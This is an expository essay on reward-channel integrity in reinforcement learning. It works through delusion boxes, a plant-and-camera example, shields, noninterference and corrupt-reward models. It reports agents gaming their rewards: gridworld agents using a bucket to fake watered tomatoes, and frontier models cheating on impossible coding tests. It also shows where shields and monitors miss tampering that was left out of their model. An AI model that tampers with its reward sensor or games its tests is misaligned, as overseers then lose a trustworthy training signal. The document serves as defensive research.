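# Reward-channel integrity: safety rules over single runs and comparisons between runs

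## The reward channel, single runs, and the rules that shields enforce

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, its environment changes in response, and the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In the standard theory, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

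The designer wants the reward to measure something in the world, called the true state, such as whether a drone delivered its package or whether a plant has water. A reward channel, made up of sensors, grading code and sometimes people, always stands between the true state and the number the agent receives. An agent tampers when it influences its reward by any route other than the true state. Tampering is especially bad during training, because the corrupted reward then reinforces the behaviour that corrupted it.

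Engineers can already keep a learning agent away from particular outcomes with a shield, a component that blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation of a written safety rule, such as that a car never drives over a cliff. Shields come with proofs and work both during and after training. Could a shield also keep an agent away from its own reward signal?

If there is a difficulty, it lies in writing the rule. A shield's rule is one that each run of the system passes or fails on its own. "The reward reflects the world and not the agent's interference" sounds more like a claim about what the reward would have been had the agent not interfered. Computer security handles such claims by comparing runs, as in the requirement known as noninterference.

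### The delusion box

The worry dates back to at least 2011, when Ring and Orseau described a hypothetical device called the delusion box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The box sits between the agent and an inner environment. When the inner environment produces an observation *o*, the box applies a function *d* to it, and the agent receives *d*(*o*). The agent chooses *d* itself, because each of its actions includes both a program for the box and an ordinary action on the inner environment. At the start, *d* is the identity function, which changes nothing.

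A reinforcement learner's reward is part of its observation, so the agent can program the box to output the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose *p* is the probability the agent assigns to its environment containing a box, and *r̄* is the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than *p*. Leaving it alone is worth less than *p*·*r̄* + (1 − *p*), where the second term generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore worth more when *p* > 1/(2 − *r̄*). If the agent can earn half the maximum reward without the box, the threshold is two thirds, and it rises as *r̄* approaches 1.

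The argument concerns an idealised agent and is somewhat informal. Ring and Orseau present "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, as Hibbard (2011) also points out in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe in the box, and in the first part of their paper nothing can harm an agent that blinds itself. The result does not extend to an agent whose utility consists in learning about its environment. On their account, such an agent would not use the box consistently, because the box hides what there is to learn.

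Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), in an edit to a LessWrong wiki page, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier, similar argument about AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learner that behaves optimally but cannot be computed. The argument is that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and its users could then no longer train it through that channel.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, express the same idea in a form that is easier to use. They distinguish an inner reward *ř* from the observed reward *r* = *d*ₛ(*ř*), where the distorting function *d*ₛ depends on the state *s* of the environment. If the agent has rigged its sensor to always report 1, *d*ₛ returns 1 for every input. In Ring and Orseau's version the agent issues the distortion as an instruction at each step, whereas here the state of the environment determines it, so a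 model of the environment can include it.

### A plant and a camera

The problem arises even in a very small world. An agent looks after one plant, which is either wet or dry. A camera points at the plant, and its lens is either clear or covered by a picture of a wet plant. At each step the agent can water the plant, cover the lens or idle. Watering makes a dry plant wet by the next step. Covering is permanent. A wet plant may dry out at any step, whatever the agent does. The reward is 1 if the camera shows a wet plant and 0 if it shows a dry one.

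| Plant | Camera | What the camera shows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | clear | a dry plant | 0 |
| wet | clear | a wet plant | 1 |
| dry | covered | a picture of a wet plant | 1 |
| wet | covered | a picture of a wet plant | 1 |

The true state is the wetness of the plant. The reward channel is the camera, anything hanging in front of it, and the code that turns the image into a number. The number is wrong only when the plant is dry and the camera is covered. When the plant is wet and the camera is covered, the number is right by coincidence, since the picture covering the camera would produce the same number if the plant were dry.

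An agent that maximises reward has a reason to cover the lens even if it is a good gardener. Suppose a wet plant dries out with a probability of 3% per step and the agent waters whenever it sees a dry plant. Over a long run the plant is wet about 97% of the time, so gardening earns the agent about 0.97 per step, while covering the lens with the picture earns it 1 per step.

This example is modeled on the tomato-watering task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small grid environments for testing safety problems in reinforcement learning. The agent waters tomatoes by walking onto their tiles. Each tomato has a 3% chance of drying at every step, and the reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and while the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered. The effect ends when the agent leaves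 the cell, whereas the picture over the camera is permanent. The suite also keeps a second score, the performance function, which counts the tomatoes that really are watered and which the agent never sees.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each task. On the tomato task, both learned to collect high reward but scored badly on the hidden performance function. The researchers were not surprised, since nothing in either algorithm addresses the problem. They also ask how the agent should know that the bucket is a cheat rather than an ingenious device, like a sprinkler that waters everything at once, when the reward is the same either way.

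Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later converted the suite to text and tested four language models on it without any training. On the tomato task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward against 3.41 on the hidden score, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.72 against 3.64. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it apparently stayed out of the bucket.

These gaps are weaker evidence of tampering than they look. The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, so a model may have entered the bucket without knowing that the tomatoes needed water. Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of stating the goal only on a different task, a boat race, where it helped one model considerably but left it well behind a stronger one. An agent can approach the maximum observed reward on the tomato task, around 55, by standing in the bucket throughout, but none of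 the four models came close to it.

### Rules about one run

A trace is the record of one run, step by step. For the plant, each entry holds the state, the reward and the action that follows. The run in which the agent covers the lens at once and then does nothing begins like this:

(dry, clear, 0) → cover → (dry, covered, 1) → idle → (dry, covered, 1) → idle → …

A trace property is a requirement that each trace passes or fails on its own. Formally it is just a set of traces, the allowed ones, and a system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. Nobody needs to look at a second trace to judge the first. (Requirements that may depend on how traces relate to one another have a name of their own, hyperproperties.)

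The usual language for trace properties is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, here *wet* and *covered*, joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time. X φ holds if φ holds at the next step, F φ if φ holds at some step from now on, and φ U ψ if φ holds until ψ does. The operator that matters most for shields is G, "always". A trace satisfies G φ if φ holds at every position in it. So

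G ¬*covered*

is the rule that the camera is never covered, and the trace above fails it at its second entry.

Some trace properties are much easier to enforce than others. Take

F *wet*,

the requirement that the plant is wet at some point. A trace in which the plant stays dry forever fails it, yet no finite piece of that trace proves the failure, because the agent could always water at the next step. A safety property is a trace property for which this cannot happen: every trace that violates it has a finite beginning, a "bad prefix", after which no continuation can repair the damage. An example is

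G(¬*wet* → X *wet*),

which requires that the plant is never dry for two steps in a row. The second consecutive dry step completes the bad prefix, and watering afterwards changes nothing.

According to Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a formula is a safety property if its only temporal operators are X and G and "not" appears only directly in front of propositions. The plant rule qualifies because ¬*wet* → X *wet* is equivalent to *wet* ∨ X *wet*. Adding a deadline can often turn an "eventually" into a safety property. For example, "the drone reaches its target" has no bad prefix, but "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" has one that ends when the 30 minutes are up.

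Rules of this kind fit well when the danger is a place or an event. In another task from the gridworld suite, a robot on an island must reach a goal without entering the water. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) writes that requirement as G(¬*in_water*) and gives the agent a reward of 100 for satisfying it. Whether the robot is in the water is a fact about one step of one run.

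Whether the camera is covered is just as plain a fact about it, and in that respect G ¬*covered* is an equally good rule. But it forbids only one known trick, it doesn't mention the reward, and a specifier can write it only after thinking of the picture. Leike and colleagues remark that the designer in the tomato task had not planned for the bucket.

### From a rule to a shield

Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that continually respond to outside inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They wanted the agent to learn an optimal policy while the system as a whole always obeyed a safety property, even early in training, when the agent acts more or less at random.

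The designer supplies two things. The first is the safety property. An algorithm translates it into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as a bad prefix is complete. This translation can require a lot of computation. Alechina and Logan give its complexity as double exponential in the length of the formula.

The other is an abstract model of the environment. It need not be detailed, and it may have finitely many states even if the real environment has infinitely many. It uses labels in place of full states, so an observer function has to map each real state to a label such as "level above 99 litres". The model must be conservative, meaning that it allows every sequence of labels and actions the real environment can produce.

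The algorithm then combines the automaton and the model into a game that treats the environment as the agent's opponent. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an error state. To solve the game, the algorithm finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid error states forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all non-error states and removes each state where, for every action available to the agent, the environment has a response that leads out of the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

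Alechina and Logan illustrate the procedure with three states, 0, 1 and 2, of which only 2 is an error. In state 1, the environment can force a move to state 2 whether the agent chooses "stay" or "go", so the first round removes state 1 even though it is not itself an error. In state 0, "stay" keeps the agent in state 0. The winning region therefore contains only state 0, and the shield allows only "stay".

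State 1 corresponds to the car that is still on the road but can no longer brake before the cliff. A shield's main advantage over a simple alarm is that it looks several steps ahead in this way. Alshiekh and colleagues use the running example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and consumers draw off 0 to 1. Each valve setting must last at least three seconds to reduce wear. The combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6. The 93-litre limit follows from the rule and the model together, rather than being written into the rule.

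Once the winning region is known, the shield permits in each state exactly those actions that keep the play inside the region under every possible reply. It is as permissive as it can be, because each action it blocks could, in some environment consistent with the model, lead to a violation that nothing later could prevent.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action in the learning loop. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A shield that acts afterward checks the chosen action and replaces it with a safe one if necessary. This second arrangement works even with a finished policy that has no information about the shield, but when the shield replaces an action, the reward could be credited to either the chosen action or its replacement. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommend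 crediting the action that the environment executed.

In both arrangements the shield acts on the agent's actions, while the reward goes from the environment to the agent by a separate path. A designer may let the shield add penalties for risky actions, but the shield does not inspect or repair the reward. It can therefore protect the reward channel only by stopping actions that would corrupt it.

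### What the guarantee depends on

Könighofer and colleagues report in *Communications of the ACM* that the most scalable shielding methods handle models with billions of states. Where absolute safety is impossible, a probabilistic shield allows an action if careful play afterwards can keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps below a threshold. In one of their demonstrations, a simulated drone delivers packages between buildings in gusty wind. Shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% led to faster learning and higher reward than no shield or a shield that tolerated no risk.

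Ordinary testing can miss failures that such guarantees would rule out. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) examined five trained navigation policies that had not collided in 100 random trials. A formal verifier found inputs on which all five would collide. A shield enforcing "always no collision" stopped the collisions, but running it at every step multiplied the computation by a factor of between 31 and 40, although it changed only 5 to 11% of the actions. They propose proving parts of the input space safe in advance and calling the shield only in the rest.

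All of these guarantees assume that the environment behaves as modelled. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, any departure by the environment from the model counts as a win for the agent. Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice". It has some logic, since the shield cannot plan for what the model leaves out, but it is worrying for reward tampering. If the designer of the plant's shield models only the plant and forgets that the agent can hang a picture in front of the lens, the shield will let the agent do so, even though the proof is correct for the model.

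The shield also needs to be given the current state, and the standard construction assumes that it is. Könighofer and colleagues report that cautious shields exist for partly observable environments, though computing policies in them is hard and sometimes undecidable. They add that a shield can guarantee that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but not that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

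The camera in front of the plant is a vision system of this kind. A shield that took its labels from the camera would receive the same label, "wet plant", in three of the four states. If the model includes covering the lens, the shield could still determine from past actions whether the agent had covered it. But once the picture was in place, the shield would need another instrument, perhaps a moisture probe in the soil, to determine whether the plant was wet.

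## Deciding which influence on the reward is allowed

A reinforcement learner should influence its reward, since that is how it learns. Whoever writes a rule to protect the reward channel therefore has to decide which influence to allow. Computer security researchers have worked on similar problems since the 1970s, mostly for shared military computers, and several of their definitions apply to reward channels too.

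### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. They were concerned with secrecy. For example, a clerk at a shared computer should see the same screen whether or not a general is working on secret files at the next terminal.

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, restate the definition as a formula about inputs and outputs. A system *q* turns a sequence of inputs *i* into a sequence of outputs *q*(*i*). Every input and output has a high part, which is secret, and a low part, which is public. Write *i*|L for what remains of *i* after deleting the high parts. The system has noninterference from high to low if, for all input sequences *i*₁ and *i*₂,

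*i*₁|L = *i*₂|L implies *q*(*i*₁)|L = *q*(*i*₂)|L.

The formula compares two runs and requires identical public outputs whenever their input sequences differ only in the secret parts. If the clerk's screen shows 7, nobody can tell from that run alone whether the 7 is a leak, because that depends on what the screen would have shown if the general had done something else. For systems that behave randomly, Tschantz and colleagues compare probability distributions over outputs instead of single outputs, and prove that this version amounts to the absence of a causal effect.

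In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) uses a different form of the definition. He assigns every action to a domain, such as a group of users or a component of the machine. To check whether other domains interfere with domain *v*, he takes a run, deletes ("purges") all actions of the domains that must not influence *v*, and replays the rest. The system is secure if *v*'s next action always produces the same output after the purged run as after the full one. This form suits the reward problem because the purged run shows what the reward would have been if the agent had not taken the actions that must not influence it.

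### From secrecy to integrity

Protecting a reward requires integrity rather than secrecy, because it matters who can corrupt the reward but not who learns it. The formula for secrecy also works for integrity, with untrusted input replacing the secret and trusted output replacing the public screen. *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, by Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, gives the example of an aircraft whose in-flight entertainment system must not affect the autopilot, although the autopilot may send the estimated arrival time to the passengers' screens.

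Kenneth Biba worked out the reversal in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, before noninterference had a name. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes that almost anyone may read. A malicious change to it could wreck logistics in a national emergency, so a secrecy label alone cannot describe how to protect it. Biba gives every program and every piece of data a separate integrity level. Under his strict integrity policy, a program may read only data at its own level or higher and write only to data at its own level or lower. He proves that no chain of reads and writes can then carry information to a higher level than the one where it started.

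The MITRE report also separates direct threats, which it compares to a knife attack, from indirect ones, which it compares to poisoning someone's food. An agent that overwrites the reward in memory is a direct threat. Hanging a picture in front of the camera is closer to an indirect one, because the grading code runs as written but on bad input.

Strict integrity would stop both attacks on the plant's reward, but it would also stop the gardening. The agent may water the plant only if the plant's integrity level is no higher than the agent's. The camera may look at the plant only if the camera's level is no higher than the plant's, and it may write the reward only if the reward's level is no higher than the camera's. The reward is therefore no more trustworthy than the agent. To avoid that, the designer has to forbid either watering or looking.

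Biba writes that the work must start by isolating the "proper modifications", and that these depend on the application. For the plant, watering is a proper modification and covering the lens is not, but the integrity levels cannot represent this difference.

### Two routes to the reward

Plain noninterference from the agent's actions to the reward fails for the same reason. Suppose the weather determines when the plant dries out, and that the weather is trusted input while the agent's actions are untrusted. Consider two runs with the same weather, both starting with a dry plant and a clear lens. In one run the agent waters the plant and the next reward is 1, while in the other it idles and the next reward is 0. The trusted inputs are equal but the rewards differ, so the system violates noninterference, even though the agent that got the reward only watered the plant as intended. A system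 that satisfied the requirement would give the same rewards whatever the agent did, so every policy would score the same and the agent could learn nothing from its reward.

The actions reach the reward by two routes:

action → plant → reward

action → camera → reward

The designer wants to keep the upper route open and close the lower one. Both pass through the camera. In the upper route, the agent waters the plant and the camera records the change in it, while in the lower route the agent changes the camera itself by covering the lens.

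Rushby describes the same difficulty in a device that encrypts network traffic. Plain messages arrive on the Red side and leave for the network on the Black side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, Crypto, while the header goes through another unit, the Bypass, because it has to stay readable for the network to deliver the message. The designer wants Red to influence Black only through Crypto or the Bypass, a policy Rushby calls channel control. Any working device violates the rule "Red does not interfere with Black", because everything Black sends originates with Red, and the rule "Red may interfere with Black" would allow unencrypted text to pass directly between them. Under channel control, the permission is intransitive, meaning that Red may influence Crypto and Crypto may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly.

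Listing the permitted influences without changing the definition, as Goguen and Meseguer first suggested, does not work. Suppose A may influence B, B may influence C, and A may not influence C. The purge for C deletes everything A did, regardless of what B did afterwards, so A's actions must not affect what C observes, even through B. Rushby finds only one sensible reading of such a policy, in which B consists of two isolated halves, one that A can affect and one that can affect C. In our example, the agent would water one half of the plant and the camera would view only the other.

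Haigh and Young repaired the definition in the 1980s by deleting an action of A only if no permitted go-between acts after it. Rushby's formal version goes through a run backwards and keeps a set of domains whose actions can still legitimately reach C. The set starts with only C. If an action's domain may directly influence a member of the set, the action stays and its domain joins the set. Otherwise the purge deletes the action. The system is secure if C's next action has the same output after the remaining actions as after the full run.

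To apply this to the plant, we assume that the agent influences the plant and the plant influences the reward. The plant needs an action of its own, so we treat taking up water from the soil as an action called *drink*.

- In the run *water*, *drink*, the purge keeps *drink* because the plant may influence the reward, and then keeps *water* because the agent may influence the plant. It deletes nothing, so the agent may collect its reward of 1.
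- In the run *cover*, with a dry plant, no action of the plant follows. The purge deletes *cover*. The camera gives a reward of 1 after the full run and 0 after the purged one, which is a violation.

In the run *cover*, *drink*, the purge keeps both actions even if the soil is dry and *drink* does nothing, because *drink* comes after *cover*. The definition requires only that a go-between act afterwards, not that the influence pass through it. The camera trick still fails the test in Rushby's model, because the model includes every possible sequence of actions, including *cover* alone. In a simulator where the plant takes a turn before every camera reading, *cover* alone would never occur, so the purge would never delete anything and the system would pass with its camera unprotected. Anyone who uses the definition for such a simulator has to add runs in which the plant takes no turn.

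### Labelling actions or labelling the state

A simpler approach needs no go-between. The specifier can divide the agent's actions into gardening (*water* and *idle*) and tampering (only *cover*). The rule is plain noninterference from tampering to the reward, which means that deleting every *cover* from a run must leave the rewards unchanged. Watering stays in the run, so it still earns its reward. This rule is correct and easy to understand for the plant as described so far.

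A rule that classifies each action as either gardening or tampering fails when one action does both. Suppose watering splashes the lens, and drops on the lens make any plant look wet. If *water* counts as gardening, the rule allows whatever reward the splash produces. If it counts as tampering, the reward must be the same with and without watering, so the agent earns nothing extra for actually watering the plants.

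Finer labels such as "water carefully" and "water carelessly" help only if each action fits only one label, and often that isn't so. In the tomato gridworld of Leike and colleagues, the same step north can water a tomato or put the bucket over the agent's head, depending on where the agent stands. To label it correctly, the specifier has to look at the state.

Deleting actions also cannot reveal anything that was in place before the run began. If the designer doesn't reset the camera between training runs, a picture from yesterday's run may still cover the lens today, and today's run contains no *cover* to delete. Security researchers have found a similar problem, where a system hides what secret users do but leaks secrets it already held at the start. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* adds a notion called nonleakage, which concerns those initial secrets rather than whether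 anyone can observe actions.

The alternative is to label parts of the state. The specifier lists the components of the state and decides which belong to the world and which to the reward channel. Rushby provides a version of this too, in which each domain has a set of storage locations it may observe and a set it may alter. He makes three assumptions about the machine:

- The output of an action depends only on locations its domain may observe.
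- When an action changes a location, the new value depends only on locations its domain may observe.
- A domain changes only locations it may alter.

Under these assumptions, a channel-control policy holds if it permits one domain to influence another directly whenever the first may alter a location that the second may observe. For the plant, the agent may alter the soil, which the plant observes, and the plant alters its leaves, which the camera observes. The camera also observes its own lens, so the agent must not be permitted to alter the lens. Whether watering is acceptable now depends on which locations it alters, not on the name of the action. Watering that wets only the soil is acceptable, but watering that splashes the lens breaks the third assumption.

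For this to work, someone has to draw the line between the world and the sensor. An agent could leave the lens alone but spray the leaves with gloss, or replace the plant with a plastic one. A glossy leaf could count as a false reading or as a change in the plant. Forbidding the agent to touch the leaves may be too strict, since misting them can be good gardening. Only the specifier can settle this, by saying what the reward was meant to measure.

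The boundary also has to hold in practice. The MITRE report requires a reference monitor, the component that checks access in a secure computer, to check every access, be tamper-proof, and be provably correct. An operating system can come close to meeting these requirements for a file containing grading code, but no comparable mechanism controls whether a robot arm can reach a camera lens.

Even in software, a specifier can easily leave something out. Rushby discusses an influential secrecy model by Bell and La Padula, whose version for the Multics operating system included two operations that leaked information. The model left its own access tables out of the data it protected, so information could flow through them. A reward channel has similar parts, such as a configuration file that determines which camera the grading code reads. If the specifier labels the camera but forgets the file,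 the agent can point the code at a different camera.

State labels seem the better choice when actions have side effects, as they usually do in practice. But the labels require a model of the state that separates the plant from the lens, so a specifier who has only a list of actions and a record of rewards cannot use them.

### Independence and correctness

The reward can still be wrong after the camera route is closed. If a programmer has swapped the labels "wet" and "dry" in the grading code, the agent still influences the reward only through the plant, but it learns to keep the plant dry. Rushby leaves the corresponding problem, what Crypto and the Bypass must do, out of his encryption policy and says it is a separate question.

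Birgisson and colleagues make this distinction in general terms. Integrity as independence means that untrusted input has no effect on trusted output, which is noninterference again. Integrity as invariance means that a stated relation holds between values before and after a program runs. They write this as a triple (*e*₁, *e*₂, *P*), where *e*₁ is an expression evaluated at the start, *e*₂ is one evaluated at the end, and *P* is a condition on the two results. The triple (*x*, *x*, =) requires that *x* ends with its original value, and (*x*, *x*, <) requires that it has grown. With suitable expressions, a triple can state any requirement on a program's starting and final values, so triples also cover ordinary correctness.

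An invariant of this kind applies to each run separately, and Birgisson and colleagues note that it cannot express independence. For example, among programs that read one untrusted bit and write one trusted bit, the program that always writes 0 and the program that always writes 1 are both independent of their input. An invariant that accepts both must accept all four combinations of input and output, because the two programs together produce all four. It therefore also accepts the program that copies its input to its output, even though that program's output depends entirely on its input.

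The requirement "the reward reflects the true state of the world and not the agent's interference" contains both kinds of integrity. Reflecting the true state is a correctness condition, which someone who can see the plant can check one run at a time. Excluding the agent's interference is an independence condition. Applied to the plant, it requires that two runs with the same plant history earn the same rewards, whatever else the agent did.

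Despite this difference, Birgisson and colleagues enforce both with one monitor that watches a single run. For invariants, it stores the relevant starting values and blocks the program from finishing if a condition fails. For independence, it blocks an assignment to a trusted variable if the assigned expression is untrusted or if the assignment is inside a branch whose condition depends on untrusted data. This is stricter than noninterference. If *u* is untrusted and *x* is trusted, the monitor blocks *x* := *u* − *u*, although the result is always 0. A rule about one run can thus guarantee a property that compares runs, though it also rejects some harmless behaviour.

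### True and observed rewards

Everitt and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, bring the state-labelling approach into reinforcement learning. They start from a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Corrupt Reward MDP adds a corruption function *C*. Each state *s* has a true reward *Ṙ*(*s*), which the agent never sees, and an observed reward

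*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*)).

The corruption function works like Everitt and Hutter's distorting function: it changes nothing while the lens is clear and returns 1 for every input once the lens is covered. The authors note that one could equally define the model by listing a true and an observed reward for each state. For a wet plant behind the picture, both entries would be 1, so the list would not show that the observed reward is right only by coincidence.

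In this model, corruption is a property of the state, regardless of what caused it. It includes a picture that the agent hung as well as a bug that was there from the start. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. The model therefore covers more than tampering, and a specifier who cares only about the agent's interference still has to determine which corrupt states the agent can bring about.

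The paper's best-known result is a "no free lunch" theorem about regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. The theorem assumes that the true reward could be any function of the state, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the corruption function could be anything. Under these assumptions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

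The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward *x* becomes 1 − *x* and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. For the plant, the pair looks like this:

| State | Observed reward | True reward | True reward in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry, clear | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| wet, clear | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dry, covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| wet, covered | 1 | 1 | 0 |

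The agent cannot tell from its observations which of the two environments it is in, so it behaves the same way in both. Suppose its true reward over *t* steps totals *G* in the first environment, where the best and worst possible totals are *M* and *m*. Its regret is then *M* − *G*. In the mirror image it collects *t* − *G* and the best possible total is *t* − *m*, so its regret is *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, which is the regret of the worst policy, so at least one of them is at least half of that. The good gardener, who earns 0.97 per step in the first environment, earns 0.03 in the second.

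The theorem's main limitation is that it applies only to an agent that has nothing but the observed rewards to go on and must take every possible corruption seriously. Nobody who owns a plant believes in the mirror image, and a specifier who knows that a clear lens gives correct readings has already ruled it out. The paper reaches a similar conclusion, and then assumes that certain states are safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most a fixed number of the other states are corrupt.

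Even this may not be enough. They construct environments where at most two states are corrupt and the agent can reach and stay in any state, yet an agent that maximises observed reward can still suffer nearly the worst possible regret. So can an agent that reasons about corruption and tries to maximise the true reward, because it settles on whichever observed value best indicates a high true reward, and a corrupt state can display that value too. They attribute this partly to the way an ordinary reinforcement learner learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a camera is covered, the agent then has only that camera's output to judge its accuracy by, unless it also gets information from another source, such as a person who inspects the plant from time to time.

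## Writing the condition over a single run

The correctness part of the requirement is easy to write as a rule about single runs. The reward must always be right:

G(*r* = 1 ↔ *wet*)

Here *r* is the reward and ↔ means "exactly when". More generally, let *f* be the intended reward function, which gives the reward the designer wants for each true state. The accuracy condition requires the reward to equal *f* of the true state at every step. To use this condition, the specifier must be able to write down *f*, and the trace must record the true state as well as the reward.

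### Checking the four states

| Plant | Camera | Reward | Intended reward | Accuracy condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | clear | 0 | 0 | holds |
| wet | clear | 1 | 1 | holds |
| dry | covered | 1 | 0 | fails |
| wet | covered | 1 | 1 | holds |

If the agent covers the lens over a dry plant, the run violates the accuracy condition at its second entry. Nothing the agent does later can make that reward correct, so the first two entries form a bad prefix, and the condition is a safety property. The condition also rules out tricks the specifier never thought of, such as changing the grading code, because it doesn't mention pictures or lenses.

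So reward integrity can be a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, found that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property, but they call this only suggestive because the field has no agreed definition of an information-flow policy. Their finding also doesn't cover the accuracy condition, which is a correctness condition. The accuracy condition still guarantees independence, because if the reward equals *f* of the plant's state in every run, any two runs with the same plant history must have the same rewards.

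The accuracy condition requires more than independence, though. The grading program with swapped labels fails it, and so does a camera that misreads the plant once because of a flash of sunlight. Real cameras occasionally make such errors, so hardly any real reward channel would fully satisfy the condition.

A specifier can relax the condition and still have a safety property. If *wrong* marks a step where the reward differs from the intended one, then

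G ¬(*wrong* ∧ X *wrong* ∧ X X *wrong*)

tolerates up to two wrong rewards in a row. For rewards on a scale, the rule can instead allow a small gap between the observed and the intended reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* considers a similar bound as an assumption about the environment and rejects it, because all of the paper's opening examples of corruption violate it. That is good news for someone writing a rule, since a rule with a small enough tolerance would flag all of those examples.

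### Knowing the intended reward

In a few evaluations, the intended reward is known in advance. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict the task description, so an honest solution cannot pass. The intended reward is 0 in every run, and the accuracy condition reduces to "the tests never pass", which anyone can check from one run. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested four frontier models on ImpossibleBench, and the models cheated on 78 to 100% of the impossible tasks. The method works only because the designers made the tasks impossible, since a pass on an ordinary task may or may not be honest.

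Usually nobody can write *f* down. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives the example of a robot meant to keep a house clean, since "cleanliness" is hard to measure objectively. Leike and colleagues could write a hidden performance function for each of their gridworlds because they had built the gridworlds. They say that in real cases this function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and that even the designer has no access to it. Even for the plant, whoever writes *f* has to decide whether "wet" refers to the leaves or the soil, and whether a drowned plant counts.

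Learning *f* from people's judgments may not solve this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a reward function learned from 1,800 preferences between pairs of runs in a tomato-watering gridworld. The true reward function gave reward only for watering a tomato, which happened on the agent's first visit to it. In many of the pairs, the preferred run was the one with more visits to tomato cells, so the learned function rewarded the agent every time it entered such a cell. An agent trained on it stayed on one tomato. An accuracy condition that used the learned function as *f* would not flag this behavior.

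A specifier who has *f* and a reliable reading of the true state could use them to set the agent's reward directly. Sometimes the reading takes too much effort to repeat at every training step, for example when a person has to visit the plant. Occasional visits can reveal a violation, but they cannot establish that the reward was right at every step in between. If the reading is easy to take at every step, basing the reward on it makes sense, but the instrument then becomes part of the reward channel and the agent has a reason to tamper with it.

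### Two runs with the same record

The accuracy condition's other assumption, a trusted reading of the true state, is harder to do without. Consider two runs that both start with a dry plant and a clear lens. In the first, the agent waters the plant:

(dry, clear, 0) → water → (wet, clear, 1) → idle → (wet, clear, 1) → …

In the second, it covers the lens:

(dry, clear, 0) → cover → (dry, covered, 1) → idle → (dry, covered, 1) → …

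The accuracy condition accepts the first run and rejects the second. Now suppose the checker sees only the camera's picture and the reward. Both runs leave the same record:

(dry plant, 0) → (wet plant, 1) → (wet plant, 1) → …

A rule about single runs is a set of allowed records. Both runs have the same record, so any rule over these facts accepts both or rejects both. A rule that rejects both forbids successful gardening.

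A shield also knows the agent's actions, since it has to approve them, and in this example *water* and *cover* tell the two runs apart. That stops working when the actions are the same. For example, yesterday's picture may still be hanging in front of the lens when today's run begins. Compare a run with a wet plant and a clear lens,

(wet, clear, 1) → idle → (wet, clear, 1) → …

with a run that starts behind the old picture:

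(dry, covered, 1) → idle → (dry, covered, 1) → …

In both runs, the camera always shows a wet plant, the reward is always 1, and the agent only idles. The same problem can arise within a day if *water* sometimes hits the soil and sometimes only splashes the lens.

Bollig (2026) treats this problem for monitors in general in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*. In one example, a system shows the signal *p* at every step, whether or not an invisible error has occurred, so the observer can never learn of the error. In another, a different signal, *r*, appears soon after every error and never otherwise, so the observer can work out that an error has happened. A third system also shows *r* after every error, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. A moisture probe in the soil would put the plant's checker in the second situation, while a person who visits at unpredictable intervals leaves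 it in something like the third.

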